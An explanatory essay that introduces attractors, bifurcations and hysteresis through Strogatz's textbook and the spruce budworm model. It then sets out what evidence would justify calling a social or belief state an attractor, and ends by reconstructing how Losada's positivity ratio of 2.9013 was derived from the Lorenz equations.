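# Attractors as models of lasting social and epistemic states, and the limits of the analogy

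## Attractors, thresholds and bifurcations in Strogatz's textbook

Nonlinear dynamics is the branch of mathematics that studies change in systems whose equations contain products, powers or other functions of the changing quantities, so that doubling a cause need not double its effect. Its standard examples come from physics, engineering and biology, and include lasers, buckling beams, electrical circuits and insect outbreaks. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from every nearby starting point and returns to after a small push. A marble in a bowl has one attractor, the bottom. A light switch has two, up and down, and a finger has to push the lever past the middle before it moves the rest of the way by itself.

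Writers on society have borrowed the terms *attractor*, *basin*, *threshold* and *bifurcation* from dynamical systems theory to explain why a conflict outlives the people who began it, why a community goes on believing something false, why a language loses its speakers or why a poor region stays poor. But each term has an exact meaning, so anyone who applies one makes a claim that may be false. Someone who calls a feud an attractor claims that something pulls the parties back into it after a truce, not merely that it has lasted a long time.

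People usually learn the exact meanings of these terms from a textbook by Steven Strogatz, an applied mathematician at Cornell University. *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos* (Strogatz, 1994) is for newcomers who know some calculus, and it favours pictures and worked cases over proofs. The third edition (Routledge, 2024) adds a chapter on synchronisation and exercises on climate, but still moves from systems with one changing quantity to systems with two, and then to chaos. The social cases borrow mostly from the early chapters on one quantity.

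### Reading behaviour from a graph

Strogatz's simplest systems are described by a single *state variable*, x, whose rate of change depends only on its present value: dx/dt = f(x). The traditional approach is to find a formula for x at every future time, but often no usable formula exists, and those that do exist can be very hard to read. The solution of dx/dt = sin x, for example, involves a logarithm of sums of cosecants and cotangents. Strogatz instead graphs sin x against x. Where the curve is above the horizontal axis, x increases; where it is below, x decreases; and where it crosses the axis, x stays constant. The graph shows where x will end up from any starting value, but not how long it will take to get there.

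The equation dx/dt = α + βx − x³ shows nearly all the behaviour that social writers have in mind. Strogatz writes h and r for α and β. These are *parameters*, quantities that stay fixed, or change only slowly, while x moves. When β is above zero, the term βx pushes x further from zero. The term −x³ pulls x back towards zero, weakly when x is small and strongly enough to outweigh the other terms when x is large. The constant α biases x to one side.

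When β = 1 and α = 0, the right-hand side is x − x³, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. At these values, called *fixed points*, x does not change. Between 0 and 1 the rate is positive, so x rises towards 1; above 1 the rate is negative, so x falls towards 1. By symmetry, every negative starting value leads to −1. The points −1 and 1 are therefore *stable*, meaning that small disturbances die out. The point 0 is *unstable*. A system placed exactly there would stay, but even the smallest disturbance would grow and move it towards −1 or 1.

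An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting values that lead to it. Here the basin of 1 is every positive number, the basin of −1 is every negative number, and 0 is the *threshold* between them. A system with two attractors under the same conditions is *bistable*. Stability guarantees recovery only from small pushes. If a push moves x from 1 to 0.1, x climbs back to 1, but if the push moves it slightly further, to −0.1, x slides to −1 and stays there after the push has ended.

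### What counts as an attractor

For a single point on a line, "stable fixed point" and "attractor" mean the same thing. Strogatz gives a more general definition for more complicated systems, which *Introduction To Dynamical Systems And Chaos*, Xu's lecture notes based on the book, restates. An attractor is a closed set of states with three properties. It is invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. It attracts an open set of starting points, meaning that it is surrounded by a margin of states from which the system's distance to the set shrinks to zero. It is also minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it has the other two properties. The attractor's basin is the largest region from which the system approaches it.

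The cubic shows what each condition excludes. The threshold 0 is invariant, but it attracts nothing. The whole interval from −1 to 1 is invariant and attracts every starting value, but it is not minimal because it contains two smaller attractors, the points −1 and 1. An observer who noticed only that x always ends up between −1 and 1 would miss that there are two destinations and that the starting value determines which one x reaches. Gustafsson (2018), in *Strange attractors and Lyapunov dimension*, gives a similar case with two state variables, in which a path from an unstable point to a stable one attracts nearby states but is not minimal.

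Strogatz adds that mathematicians still disagree about the exact definition. The disagreement is partly over words. McGehee (1998), for instance, applies "attractor" to sets that other authors would call only "attracting", because they reserve "attractor" for sets with further properties. In the looser usage, the whole interval from −1 to 1 is an attractor. The difference rarely matters to working scientists, but an author who says that a society "has an attractor" may mean only that it stays within bounds.

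Attractors need not be points. A *limit cycle* is an isolated loop of states. When it is stable, nearby paths spiral towards it and the system settles into a repeating oscillation. On a *strange attractor*, such as the butterfly-shaped one of the Lorenz equations, the system never repeats itself, and two paths that start almost identically separate exponentially fast. Neither can occur in a one-variable equation of the form dx/dt = f(x), because f(x) gives x only one direction of change at each value, so x can never reverse and return to a value it has left.

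### The fold, and why going back is not enough

A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or the stability of fixed points, or of other attractors, as a parameter passes a critical value. Lowering α in the cubic slides the whole graph of the rate of change downwards. The graph has a hump to the right of zero, whose sides cross the axis at the threshold and the upper attractor. As the hump sinks, these two points move towards each other. They meet at x = 0.58 when α = −0.385, where only the peak of the hump touches the axis, and neither exists for any lower α.

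Strogatz calls the event a saddle-node bifurcation and remarks that the field is full of conflicting names; *fold* is a common alternative. The critical value follows from elementary calculus. The expression βx − x³ reaches its peak at x = √(β/3), where its height is (2β/3)√(β/3), and with β = 1 that height is 0.385. These are the positions for several values of α, worked out from the equation:

| α | Lower attractor | Threshold | Upper attractor | Rate of recovery at the upper attractor |
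|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.30 | −1.13 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| −0.385 | −1.15 | 0.58 (merged) | 0.58 (merged) | 0 |
| −0.50 | −1.19 | none | none | none |

As α falls from 0 to −0.385, a system at the upper attractor drifts from 1 to 0.58. Any further decrease in α, however small, sends it to −1.15, because the upper attractor no longer exists.

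Suppose someone now tries to undo the damage by raising α again. At α = −0.3 the upper attractor exists again, at 0.79, but the system stays at the lower attractor, which is at −1.13. At α = 0, where the system used to rest at 1, it now rests at −1. The lower attractor disappears only when α reaches +0.385, and x then jumps to 1.15. Strogatz calls this lack of reversibility *hysteresis*. Between the critical values of −0.385 and +0.385, the state depends on which side the system came from as well as on α.

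When β is zero or negative, the equation has one fixed point whatever the value of α, and x follows α smoothly down and back up. When β is 0.5, two attractors exist only for α between −0.136 and +0.136. The same equation can therefore produce sudden or gradual change, depending on β. Strogatz draws the fixed points above the plane of α and β as a surface that folds over on itself, and catastrophe theory took its name for such jumps from this picture.

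### Slower and slower recovery

The last column of the table shows how quickly the system recovers from a small displacement as it approaches the fold. Close to a fixed point x*, a small displacement grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the slope of f at x*. For the cubic, this slope is β − 3x*². At α = 0 the upper attractor is at 1 and the slope is −2, so a displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). The rate of recovery falls to 0.86 at α = −0.3, to 0.19 at α = −0.38 and to zero at the fold. A small displacement takes about 1.2 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its size at α = 0, 2.7 at α = −0.3 and 12 at α = −0.38. Physicists call this slowing of recovery near the fold *critical slowing down*.

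The recovery rate falls faster as the system nears the fold. At α = −0.3 the system has covered more than three quarters of the distance to the fold and still recovers at 43 per cent of its original rate. Very near the fold, the rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. Slowing down also occurs at other bifurcations. Strogatz introduces it with the equation dx/dt = rx − x³ as r rises to zero, where a single attractor splits into two that move apart gradually, without any jump. Slow recovery therefore shows that an attractor is weakening, but does not by itself show that a collapse will follow, which limits its use as a warning.

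### The ball in the landscape

Many readers first meet attractors as a drawing of a ball among hills and valleys, which is exact for systems with one state variable. If the height V(x) is defined so that dx/dt = −dV/dx, then x always moves downhill, at a speed equal to the steepness of the slope. For the cubic, V(x) = −αx − βx²/2 + x⁴/4. Valley floors are attractors, hilltops are thresholds, and valleys are basins. The ball must have no momentum, so Strogatz asks his readers to imagine it slogging through a thick layer of goo, which keeps it from rolling through the bottom and up the other side. An equation of this kind cannot produce a quantity that overshoots and swings back. Modelling that takes at least one more state variable.

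At α = 0 the landscape has two equal valleys, separated by a hill 0.25 high. At α = −0.3 the hill rises only 0.025 above the floor of the upper valley, but 0.62 above that of the lower one. At the fold the upper valley becomes a ledge, and beyond the fold only a slope remains there. The picture also explains critical slowing down. As Rothman (2022) points out in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, the ground is almost flat near the critical value, so the ball rolls back slowly.

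In one dimension such a landscape always exists, because V is minus the area under the graph of f. With two state variables it usually does not. If dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y), a landscape exists only where y affects the rate of x exactly as strongly, and in the same direction, as x affects the rate of y (in symbols, ∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x). Predators and prey break this condition because more prey means more predators, while more predators means fewer prey. Strogatz notes that most two-variable systems break it. He also proves that a system with a landscape can never go round in a closed loop, because its state, once moving, always goes downhill and so cannot return to where it started.

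Mathematicians can sometimes find a substitute, a quantity that falls steadily as the system nears one particular fixed point, but Strogatz says there is no systematic way to find one. Drawing a conflict or a culture with many interacting parts as balls and valleys is therefore a further assumption that has to be argued for.

### Random shocks, and states that hold without pulling

The model so far is deterministic, but small random disturbances continually affect real systems. With noise added, x fluctuates around its attractor and may occasionally cross the threshold. It then settles at the other attractor, even though α and β have not changed.

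The physicist Hendrik Kramers showed in 1940 that for weak noise the average wait for such a jump grows exponentially with the height of the hill. If the random knocks alone would typically shift x by about 0.1 in one unit of time, his formula gives an average wait of some 1,300 units at the upper attractor when α = −0.3. At α = 0, where the hill is ten times as high, the wait is about 2 × 10²² units, so the jump practically never happens. A return from the lower attractor at α = −0.3 also practically never happens. A system can therefore make a practically permanent jump well before it reaches the fold. If α stays constant, recovery does not slow down before the jump, because the attractor has not changed.

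A state can be permanent without being an attractor. Strogatz's model of population growth is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of organisms, r is their growth rate when they are few, and K is the number that the environment can support. Zero is a fixed point, because a population with nobody left to reproduce stays at zero. But it is unstable, and so not an attractor, because any small population above zero grows towards K. Zero is instead an *absorbing state*, one that a system cannot leave once it has entered. A real population could reach it if a run of bad luck killed the last few individuals.

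An even simpler case is dx/dt = 0, one of Strogatz's examples of fixed points. Every value of x is then a fixed point, and disturbances neither grow nor decay. Such a system can stay in one place for a century only because nothing has moved it. If something does move it, it stays in the new place. An observer could distinguish it from a system at an attractor only by seeing how it responds to a disturbance.

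### The spruce budworm

Strogatz closes his chapter on bifurcations with a model of spruce budworm outbreaks, which shows how much work it takes to justify terms like "threshold" and "bifurcation". The spruce budworm is a moth whose larvae eat the foliage of balsam fir in eastern Canada. It is scarce for decades at a time, then multiplies and can strip and kill most of the firs in a forest within about four years. The mathematician Donald Ludwig and the ecologists Dixon Jones and C. S. Holling developed the model. In *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems* (1978), they explain that Ludwig drafted the first equations after an hour's lecture that contained no numbers, and that the team added measurements afterwards.

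The model rests on a separation of fast from slow. Budworm can multiply fivefold in a year. A fir needs seven to ten years to replace its foliage and lives for 100 to 150. While the insects settle to an attractor, then, the forest hardly changes, and its condition can serve as a parameter. For the number of larvae N per acre the equation is

dN/dt = RN(1 − N/K) − BN²/(A² + N²).

In the first term, the insects grow at rate R until they run short of foliage, at the level K. The second term is the rate at which birds eat them. When larvae are rare, birds eat other things and meet budworm only by accident. When larvae are common, birds learn to look for them, and predation rises steeply. When larvae are everywhere, the birds are eating as fast as they can, and predation levels off at B. A is the density at which predation reaches half of B. Ludwig and colleagues stress that the exact formula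 for predation does not matter as long as it has this S-shape.

Measuring N in units of A leaves only two parameters: r = RA/B, the insects' growth rate relative to how much the birds can eat, and k = K/A, the food limit relative to the density at which birds start eating the insects heavily. For suitable values there are three fixed points above zero. Strogatz calls the lowest the refuge level, where birds keep the insects down, and the highest the outbreak level, where only the food supply limits them. Both are stable, and the point between them is the threshold.

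As the forest grows, food and the birds' search area both increase with the area of branches, so K and A rise together and k stays constant. But r rises in proportion to the branches, because the same birds have more foliage to search. From field studies in New Brunswick, Ludwig and colleagues estimated a growth rate of 1.52 a year, a half-toll density of 1.11 larvae per branch, a maximum toll of 43,200 larvae per acre per year, and 25,440 branches per acre in a full-grown forest. These values make r about 0.99 at maturity, and k is about 302.

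With k = 302, Strogatz's formulas for the folds imply that the refuge level disappears at r = 0.50, when the forest has regrown to about half its full branch area. At two fifths of full branch area, the refuge is about half a larva per branch, the threshold about two, and the outbreak level more than 300. Once the refuge has gone, the population climbs to the outbreak level, which disappears only when r has dropped to 0.013 and nearly all the branches are gone. This extreme hysteresis fits what foresters see, which is that an outbreak ends when the stand is ruined, not when conditions return to those under which it began.

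Whether an outbreak ruins the stand also depends on the ratio of the rate at which a full infestation drains the trees' reserves to the rate at which the trees rebuild them. Above 0.25, the forest has no equilibrium under attack and must decline. The team's rough estimates, based on what an informed biologist might guess, ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so they could not settle whether the forest would decline. The detailed data gave 0.71. In a computer solution of the equations using the detailed values, one cycle of regrowth, outbreak and collapse takes 43 years.

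Real budworm outbreaks are similarly spaced. The course notes *A model of an Outbreak* list outbreaks in 1910, 1940 and 1970, and the lecture chapter *Spruce budworm infestations* gives an interval of 35 years for New Brunswick. The agreement is good, but it is not an independent test of the model. In the rough version, Ludwig and colleagues chose the forest's growth rate so that outbreaks would come about 40 years apart. In the detailed version, they took their values largely from a computer simulation that Jones had already built from the New Brunswick records. As they stand, the equations also produce only one outbreak and must then be restarted with a young forest. *A model of an Outbreak* also criticizes the model's biology for leaving out parasites and disease.

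The better evidence for the model is that people who study birds, larvae and trees can check each of its terms separately. The two attractors follow from these terms and are not assumed separately. The model also accounts for something its makers did not build it to explain. In New Brunswick, foresters sprayed insecticide and got an outbreak that did not end. In the equations, partial control of the larvae can protect the trees just enough to keep the forest, and therefore the insect population, from collapsing. Trees and budworm then both persist at high levels for as long as the control continues.

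## What it takes to call a social or epistemic state an attractor

Ludwig, Jones and Holling had separate evidence for each term of the budworm equation, but people who call a feud, a false consensus or a declining language an attractor seldom have anything comparable. Usually their evidence is that the state lasted, or that it lasted and then ended quickly. How well this supports calling the state an attractor depends on what else could have produced the same history.

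### Why the vocabulary appeals

Attractor terms give a single explanation for why a state lasts, why it ends abruptly, and why two communities in the same circumstances differ because they started differently. They also explain why effects can be so out of proportion to their causes. In the cubic equation dx/dt = α + x − x³, a system at the upper attractor recovers from a downward push of 0.9 when α = 0, but when α = −0.38 a push of 0.12 moves it to the lower attractor for good.

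Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, describe a weakened system as brittle even though it looks unchanged. In Caribbean coral reefs, for example, nutrients washing off the land had favoured algae for years, but fish ate the algae. When fishing reduced the number of fish, a sea urchin took over the grazing. Then a disease struck the urchins, and algae overgrew most of the reefs. None of the research teams that had studied these reefs for decades foresaw it. This pattern makes the model appealing for describing a government that survived a civil war and then fell to a street protest.

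The idea of a threshold can be made to fit any outcome. If a state survives a shock, a writer can say that the shock fell short of the threshold, and if the state collapses, that the shock crossed it. A writer who locates the threshold only by looking back at which shocks succeeded can never be wrong, and so hasn't explained why the state survived or collapsed.

### What an analogy can carry

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse gave an influential account of how scientists reason from a familiar system to one they are studying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), she compares the two systems in columns and sorts their features using three terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features both systems are known to share, and the negative analogy consists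 of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar system that the other may or may not have. These features make an analogy useful in research because they suggest what to look for next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen. Its neutral analogies turned out to be negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron.

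The positive analogy between a feud and a marble in a bowl is that the feud has lasted a long time and has flared up again after truces. The negative analogy is that the families remember, plan and bargain, and a marble does not. The neutral analogy, meaning the properties not yet known to be shared, includes everything that would make "attractor" mean more than "long-lasting": whether a small reconciliation fades, whether there is a point beyond which peace would hold by itself, and whether some slowly changing condition could end the feud altogether. A writer who treats these properties as shared without checking them has assumed that the feud is an attractor.

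Hesse accepted an analogical argument only if the systems share observable features, the feature to be carried over is causally connected to the shared ones, and the system under study is not known to lack anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia's entry rejects the demand for observable likeness as too strict, since mathematical form alone has guided good inferences in physics. The pressure difference along a pipe is proportional to the flow, just as the voltage difference along a wire is proportional to the current, so results about one carry over to the other. But physicists had measurements supporting both laws, and without such support, shared form proves little. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments, yet the fact that white swans flock together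 is no reason to think that congruent line segments do.

For attractors, the causal requirement matters most. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl because the sides slope. A writer who calls a feud an attractor therefore has to identify what corresponds to the slope, perhaps a duty of revenge that any insult revives. Otherwise the analogy adds nothing beyond the known fact that the feud has lasted.

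A failed analogy is more useful if it is definite enough for the failure to show. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms emitted light much as tuning forks emit sound, so they searched the spectra for the patterns of a harmonic oscillator. The analogy was wrong, and they could see that the spectra did not fit it. The historian Nancy Stepan warned of a worse outcome, in which an analogy survives because researchers "construct… data that conform to it".

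*Borrowed Knowledge* (Kellert, 2008) examines why people in fields from anthropology to traffic planning took up chaos theory, the part of nonlinear dynamics concerned with unpredictable behaviour in deterministic systems. Some wanted the prestige of natural science, some wanted a reason to change their field's methods or concepts, and some wanted to justify a policy. Kellert told Chemistry World that borrowers gain "something of the aura, status and prestige" of the sciences they borrow from. He also told Complexity Explorer that chaos "has a sexy name".

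Kellert still defends some borrowing. Simple economic models can fluctuate wildly by themselves, and he accepts the methodological lesson that economists should not assume every swing has an outside cause. Others argued that governments should leave the economy alone because it is chaotic, which Kellert thinks does not follow. He also accepts metaphors as long as the writer remembers that they are metaphors. A legal system may resemble a chaotic system in some ways, but the Supreme Court is not a strange attractor. By the same standard, calling a conflict an attractor is a reasonable way to suggest that its causes lie inside the conflict and not with outside agitators, but it is not evidence that they do. Boeing (2016), in *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, complains that some basic concepts of nonlinear dynamics remain "murky or loosely adopted" in social theory, and treating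 such a suggestion as evidence is one way this happens.

### Five conditions for using the equations

Calling a social or epistemic state an attractor is only a metaphor without a model. *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2013) lists what a researcher must do before applying differential equations to anything. The list is part of a critique of the psychologist Marcial Losada, who used equations from fluid dynamics to describe emotions and met almost none of these requirements.

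1. *Define the variables.* The modeller identifies exactly which quantities describe the system. They must vary continuously and smoothly, at least to a good approximation. A count of speakers qualifies in a population of millions, where fractions of a person do not matter, but a count of votes in a jury of twelve does not. Hidden variables are allowed if the modeller specifies how they affect what people can observe.
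2. *Show that the system is self-contained.* There must be reasons to think that the variables change by themselves, without significant influence from anything the model omits.
3. *Show that it is nearly deterministic.* Chance must play at most a minor part.
4. *Show that only the present matters.* The rate of change may depend on the variables' current values but not on their past ones. A feud in which a killing forty years ago still counts breaks this condition, unless the modeller adds a variable, such as the present level of grievance, that carries the past forward.
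5. *Justify the equations.* This includes the constants, wherever the behaviour depends on them. In the cubic, for example, α and β decide whether there are two attractors or one.

Brown and colleagues allow a researcher who has strictly met the first condition to guess the equations by any means, as long as the researcher then collects data strong enough to show that the other four conditions hold, even if nobody yet understands why. This makes the equations easier to propose but much harder to support, because many different equations will fit a single decline or collapse. According to Scheffer and Carpenter, the available statistical tests for shifts between attractors need long records containing many shifts, and a society usually has one or two.

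Stochastic models include explicit randomness, so they need not be deterministic, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Models that follow individuals one at a time also don't need continuous variables, so they can handle the jury. The other requirements on the list still apply in a modified form, in which the present state must determine the probabilities of what comes next. The randomness also needs its own justification, because conclusions can depend heavily on it. In Kramers's formula, reducing the size of a typical knock from 0.1 to 0.07 lengthens the average wait for a jump at α = −0.3 from about 1,300 units of time to about 250,000.

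Social writers often describe a vicious circle instead of giving equations, such as mistrust breeding hostility and hostility breeding mistrust. A self-reinforcing loop like this is necessary for two stable states, but not sufficient. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) explain in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* that, in smooth deterministic models, a theorem rules out two stable states unless there is positive feedback somewhere. Their example is a pair of competing species, with a trickle of migrants of each. Each species harms the other, so an increase in one reduces the other, which leaves more room for the first. If each species suffers twice as much from its rival as from its own crowding, there are two stable states, and whichever species starts well ahead dominates. If each suffers half as much from its rival as from its own crowding,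 there is a single stable state, in which they coexist. The two cases differ only in the strength of the loop, which a verbal account of a vicious circle does not specify.

### What else makes a state last

Persistence alone is not evidence of an attractor, because several other things also produce it. The best studied is *heterogeneity*, meaning lasting differences between people or groups. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) starts from the fact that people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely than others to experience it again. Heckman calls this true state dependence if unemployment changes people, perhaps by depriving them of experience that employers value. He calls it spurious state dependence if they differed from the beginning in ways nobody measured, and their past unemployment only reflects those differences. The distinction matters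 for policy because a temporary job-creation programme can lower unemployment for years afterwards if unemployment itself makes people more likely to be unemployed again, but its effect ends with the programme if people simply differ.

Heckman uses urns to explain the problem. Each person draws a ball every year and puts it back, and red means a year out of work. Suppose half the people have urns with 90 per cent red balls, the other half have urns with 10 per cent, and the contents never change. Someone who draws red one year has an 82 per cent chance of drawing red the next, against 18 per cent for someone who draws black. Past draws predict future draws very well but have no effect on them. In a second scheme, everyone begins with the same urn, but each red draw adds more red balls, so a year out of work itself makes another more likely. In a third, the contents drift at random regardless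 of what people draw, so past draws predict next year's draw well but draws in the distant future badly.

Researchers cannot tell these schemes apart with a survey at one moment, so they have to follow the same people over time. When Heckman did this for married women past their childbearing years, he found that earlier employment made later employment more likely, but that methods that accounted poorly for differences between the women "dramatically overstate" the effect. Lasting differences between people can also hide a real threshold, a persistent problem in research on poverty traps.

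Even true state dependence need not involve an attractor. In George Pólya's urn, each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the share of red eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Chance in the early draws largely decides where. If someone later adds many black balls, the share of red does not tend to return to its earlier value.

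A state that is changing slowly can look stable. When managers cut the fish stock in Lake Zwemlust, a Dutch lake murky with algae, the water cleared. The lake stayed clear and full of plants for six years, then began to become murky again. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, therefore count an ecological state as stable only if it outlasts a complete turnover, in which every original individual has died and been replaced. The rule transfers well to beliefs. A doctrine that the same professors have held for thirty years does not pass unless it has also kept recruiting students who never met them.

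Outside forces may hold a state in place. A feud may last because a neighbouring government arms both families, and it may stop when the weapons stop coming. The writer has to decide what belongs to the system. Schröder and colleagues treat a factor as external if it influences the system and the system does not influence it. If the government sends weapons because the fighting continues, the supply belongs inside the model and may be what pulls the families back into the feud.

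*Absorbing states* can also last without any pull towards them. Paige and colleagues discuss a species missing from a site. It stays absent as long as no individuals arrive, but a few arrivals might multiply. Whether its absence counts as stable depends on whether arrivals are among the disturbances considered. The same question arises for a language with no speakers.

### Tests that could fail

The borrowed terms can be turned into five predictions. Each of them can fail, and each excludes only some of the rivals.

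| Test | What a positive result excludes | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The state returns after a small push | A state that lasts only because nothing has disturbed it; an absorbing state without any pull | Lasting differences; an outside force that restores the state |
| Two outcomes under the same conditions, depending on the start | Lasting differences and outside forces, if the conditions really are the same | Slow change; absorbing states; reinforcement without attractors |
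| Small pushes fade and larger ones do not | A single attractor; reinforcement without attractors | Slow return; an absorbing state on the far side |
| A hysteresis loop | A steep response that is fully reversible | A system that merely lags behind its conditions |
| Slower recovery before a shift | A sudden outside blow as the whole explanation | A gradual change without any jump |

A return to an earlier state after a shock does not show whether another lasting state was possible, as research on the bombing of Japan in the Second World War illustrates. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* found that the relative sizes of Japanese cities were robust to the bombing, and attributed the pattern of large and small cities mainly to lasting advantages of location (heterogeneity). Their later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2008), tested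 114 cities and eight industries and rejected the idea that more than one outcome was possible. Takeda and Yamagishi's *The economic dynamics of city structure* found that the layout of Hiroshima recovered within five years of the atomic bomb. It explains the recovery by people's and firms' wish to be near one another, and its estimated model has an alternative equilibrium in which the centre never recovers. Recovery is compatible with both accounts, but they disagree about whether a slightly different shock could have changed the outcome permanently.

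Two different outcomes are better evidence of two attractors the more alike the conditions were. In a laboratory, biologists grew a submerged plant and a floating plant together in identical containers, and the winner depended on how much of each they had put in. Outdoors, English gravel pits in one area have stayed clear or murky for decades, depending on how they were excavated, but the pits may also differ in other ways. It is more convincing that a temporary cut in the fish stock turned one of the murky pits clear for the long term. A gap in the data is much weaker evidence. Some Dutch ditches are thick with floating plants and others have hardly any, with few in between, but Scheffer and Carpenter warn that some underlying condition may also cluster around two values, or that the plants may respond sharply to a condition that varies smoothly. The same objection applies to surveys that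 find a population split into two camps.

Paige and colleagues distinguish a pulse, which pushes the state, from a press, which changes the conditions. A series of pulses of increasing size can locate a threshold, whereas a hysteresis loop requires a slow press in one direction and back. A system with only one attractor can also produce a loop, because it lags behind the changing conditions. If its attractor is at the current value of α and it closes the distance at a rate k, then it trails by v/k when α rises steadily at speed v, and by as much on the other side when α falls. The record then contains a loop of width 2v/k, which halves when the speed halves. In the bistable cubic without noise, the loop never becomes narrower than 0.77, the distance between the two folds, however slowly α moves. A historian with one rise and one fall at a single speed cannot compare loop widths across speeds,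 and so cannot use this difference to tell the two cases apart.

Slower recovery from small pushes is informative only if someone measured it several times before the shift. Its absence is weak evidence against an attractor, because jumps caused by random shocks happen without recovery slowing first.

Scheffer and Carpenter suggest that it would be remarkable if ecosystems did not have alternative attractors, and that the burden of proof might lie with those who deny them, because wrongly assuming that damage is reversible is the more dangerous mistake. Schröder and colleagues reviewed 35 experiments that tested for alternative stable states. Fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative stable states and 8 found none. Laboratory experiments found them in 10 of 12 cases, but field experiments, where the weather varies and nobody controls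 which organisms enter, found them in only 3 of 9. Societies are much more like the field than the laboratory, so the burden of proof should lie with a writer who claims that a society has two attractors.

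## The Lorenz equations and the critical positivity ratio

Brown and colleagues drew up their five conditions in response to a 2005 paper by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada, who studied business teams. Fredrickson and Losada claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to 1, and languish below that ratio. They gave the same figure for individuals, couples and groups of any size, and derived it from the Lorenz equations, three equations that describe a heated fluid.

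### A fluid heated from below

If the bottom of a shallow layer of fluid is slightly warmer than the top, heat passes upwards and the fluid stays still. Above a critical temperature difference, warm fluid rises, cool fluid sinks and the layer turns over in rolls. Lord Rayleigh wrote the equations for this flow, known as convection, in 1916. Sokal (2015), in *Physics envy in psychology*, recounts how Barry Saltzman turned them into an infinite set of simpler equations in 1962 and found by computer that in some conditions all but three of the variables die away. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz kept only those three:

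dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the speed of the rolls, and is negative when they turn the other way. Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between bottom and top. The parameter σ depends on the fluid and b on the shape of the rolls, while r is proportional to the temperature difference across the layer. Saltzman chose σ = 10 and b = 8/3 as an illustration, and Lorenz and most later writers kept them. With those values, the long-run behaviour depends on r:

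| r | Where the system ends up |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | X = Y = Z = 0: the fluid is at rest |
| 1 to about 24.06 | One of two fixed points, with X = Y = ±√(b(r − 1)) and Z = r − 1: steady rolls, turning one way or the other |
| About 24.06 to 24.74 | Either of those fixed points or a strange attractor, depending on the start |
| Above 24.74 | A strange attractor, except in windows of r, many of them very narrow, where the motion repeats |

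The fixed points become unstable at r = σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), which is 470/19, or about 24.7368, when σ = 10 and b = 8/3. On the strange attractor the fluid circles one way for a while and then the other, reversing at irregular intervals.

### From business meetings to 2.9013

In the 1990s Losada ran a laboratory for the computer services company EDS. Observers behind one-way mirrors listened to meetings of 60 eight-person business teams and coded what members said on three scales: positivity versus negativity, inquiry versus advocacy, and attention to others versus attention to self. Losada also counted each team's "nexi", the correlations between members' behaviour over the meeting that were significant at the 0.001 level. The average was 32 for teams that did well on business indicators, 22 for middling teams and 18 for poor ones.

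In *The complex dynamics of high performance teams* (1999), Losada set r equal to these counts, kept σ = 10 and b = 8/3, and solved the Lorenz equations on a computer. He then renamed X inquiry–advocacy, Y other–self, and Z "emotional space", which he defined as the ratio of positivity to negativity. He concluded that the best teams moved on a strange attractor, the middling ones on a limit cycle and the poor ones towards a fixed point. *Marcial Losada explains his research for our blog readers* calls fixed points and limit cycles two "types of prison" from which language can free a team. But a state that enters a strange attractor also stays there, as with any other attractor.

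Taken literally, the definition of Z caused trouble. At r = 32, Z swings between about 10 and 50, so positive remarks would have to outnumber negative ones by at least ten to one throughout a meeting. In *The role of positivity and connectivity in the performance of business teams* (2004), Losada and Emily Heaphy therefore introduced a conversion. They observed that the centre of each wing of the butterfly lies at Z = r − 1, which is the height of the fixed points. From this they subtracted 16, the value of Z at which they had started their computer runs, and divided by b:

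positivity ratio = (r − 1 − 16) ÷ 8/3

| Teams | r (nexi) | Z = r − 1 | Ratio from the formula | Ratio in the coded talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing | 32 | 31 | 5.625 | 5.614 |
| Middling | 22 | 21 | 1.875 | 1.855 |
| Low-performing | 18 | 17 | 0.375 | 0.363 |

Fredrickson and Losada reached their threshold by putting the critical value of r into the same formula, in *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing* (2005). They did not print the steps, but Brown and colleagues reconstructed them. An r of 24.7368 gives a Z of 23.7368. Subtracting 16 leaves 7.7368, and dividing by 8/3 gives 2.9013 (exactly 441/152). Fredrickson and Losada also gave an upper limit of 11.6346, beyond which flourishing would break down. Working backwards from that limit gives r = 48.0256, where they apparently believed that chaos ends.

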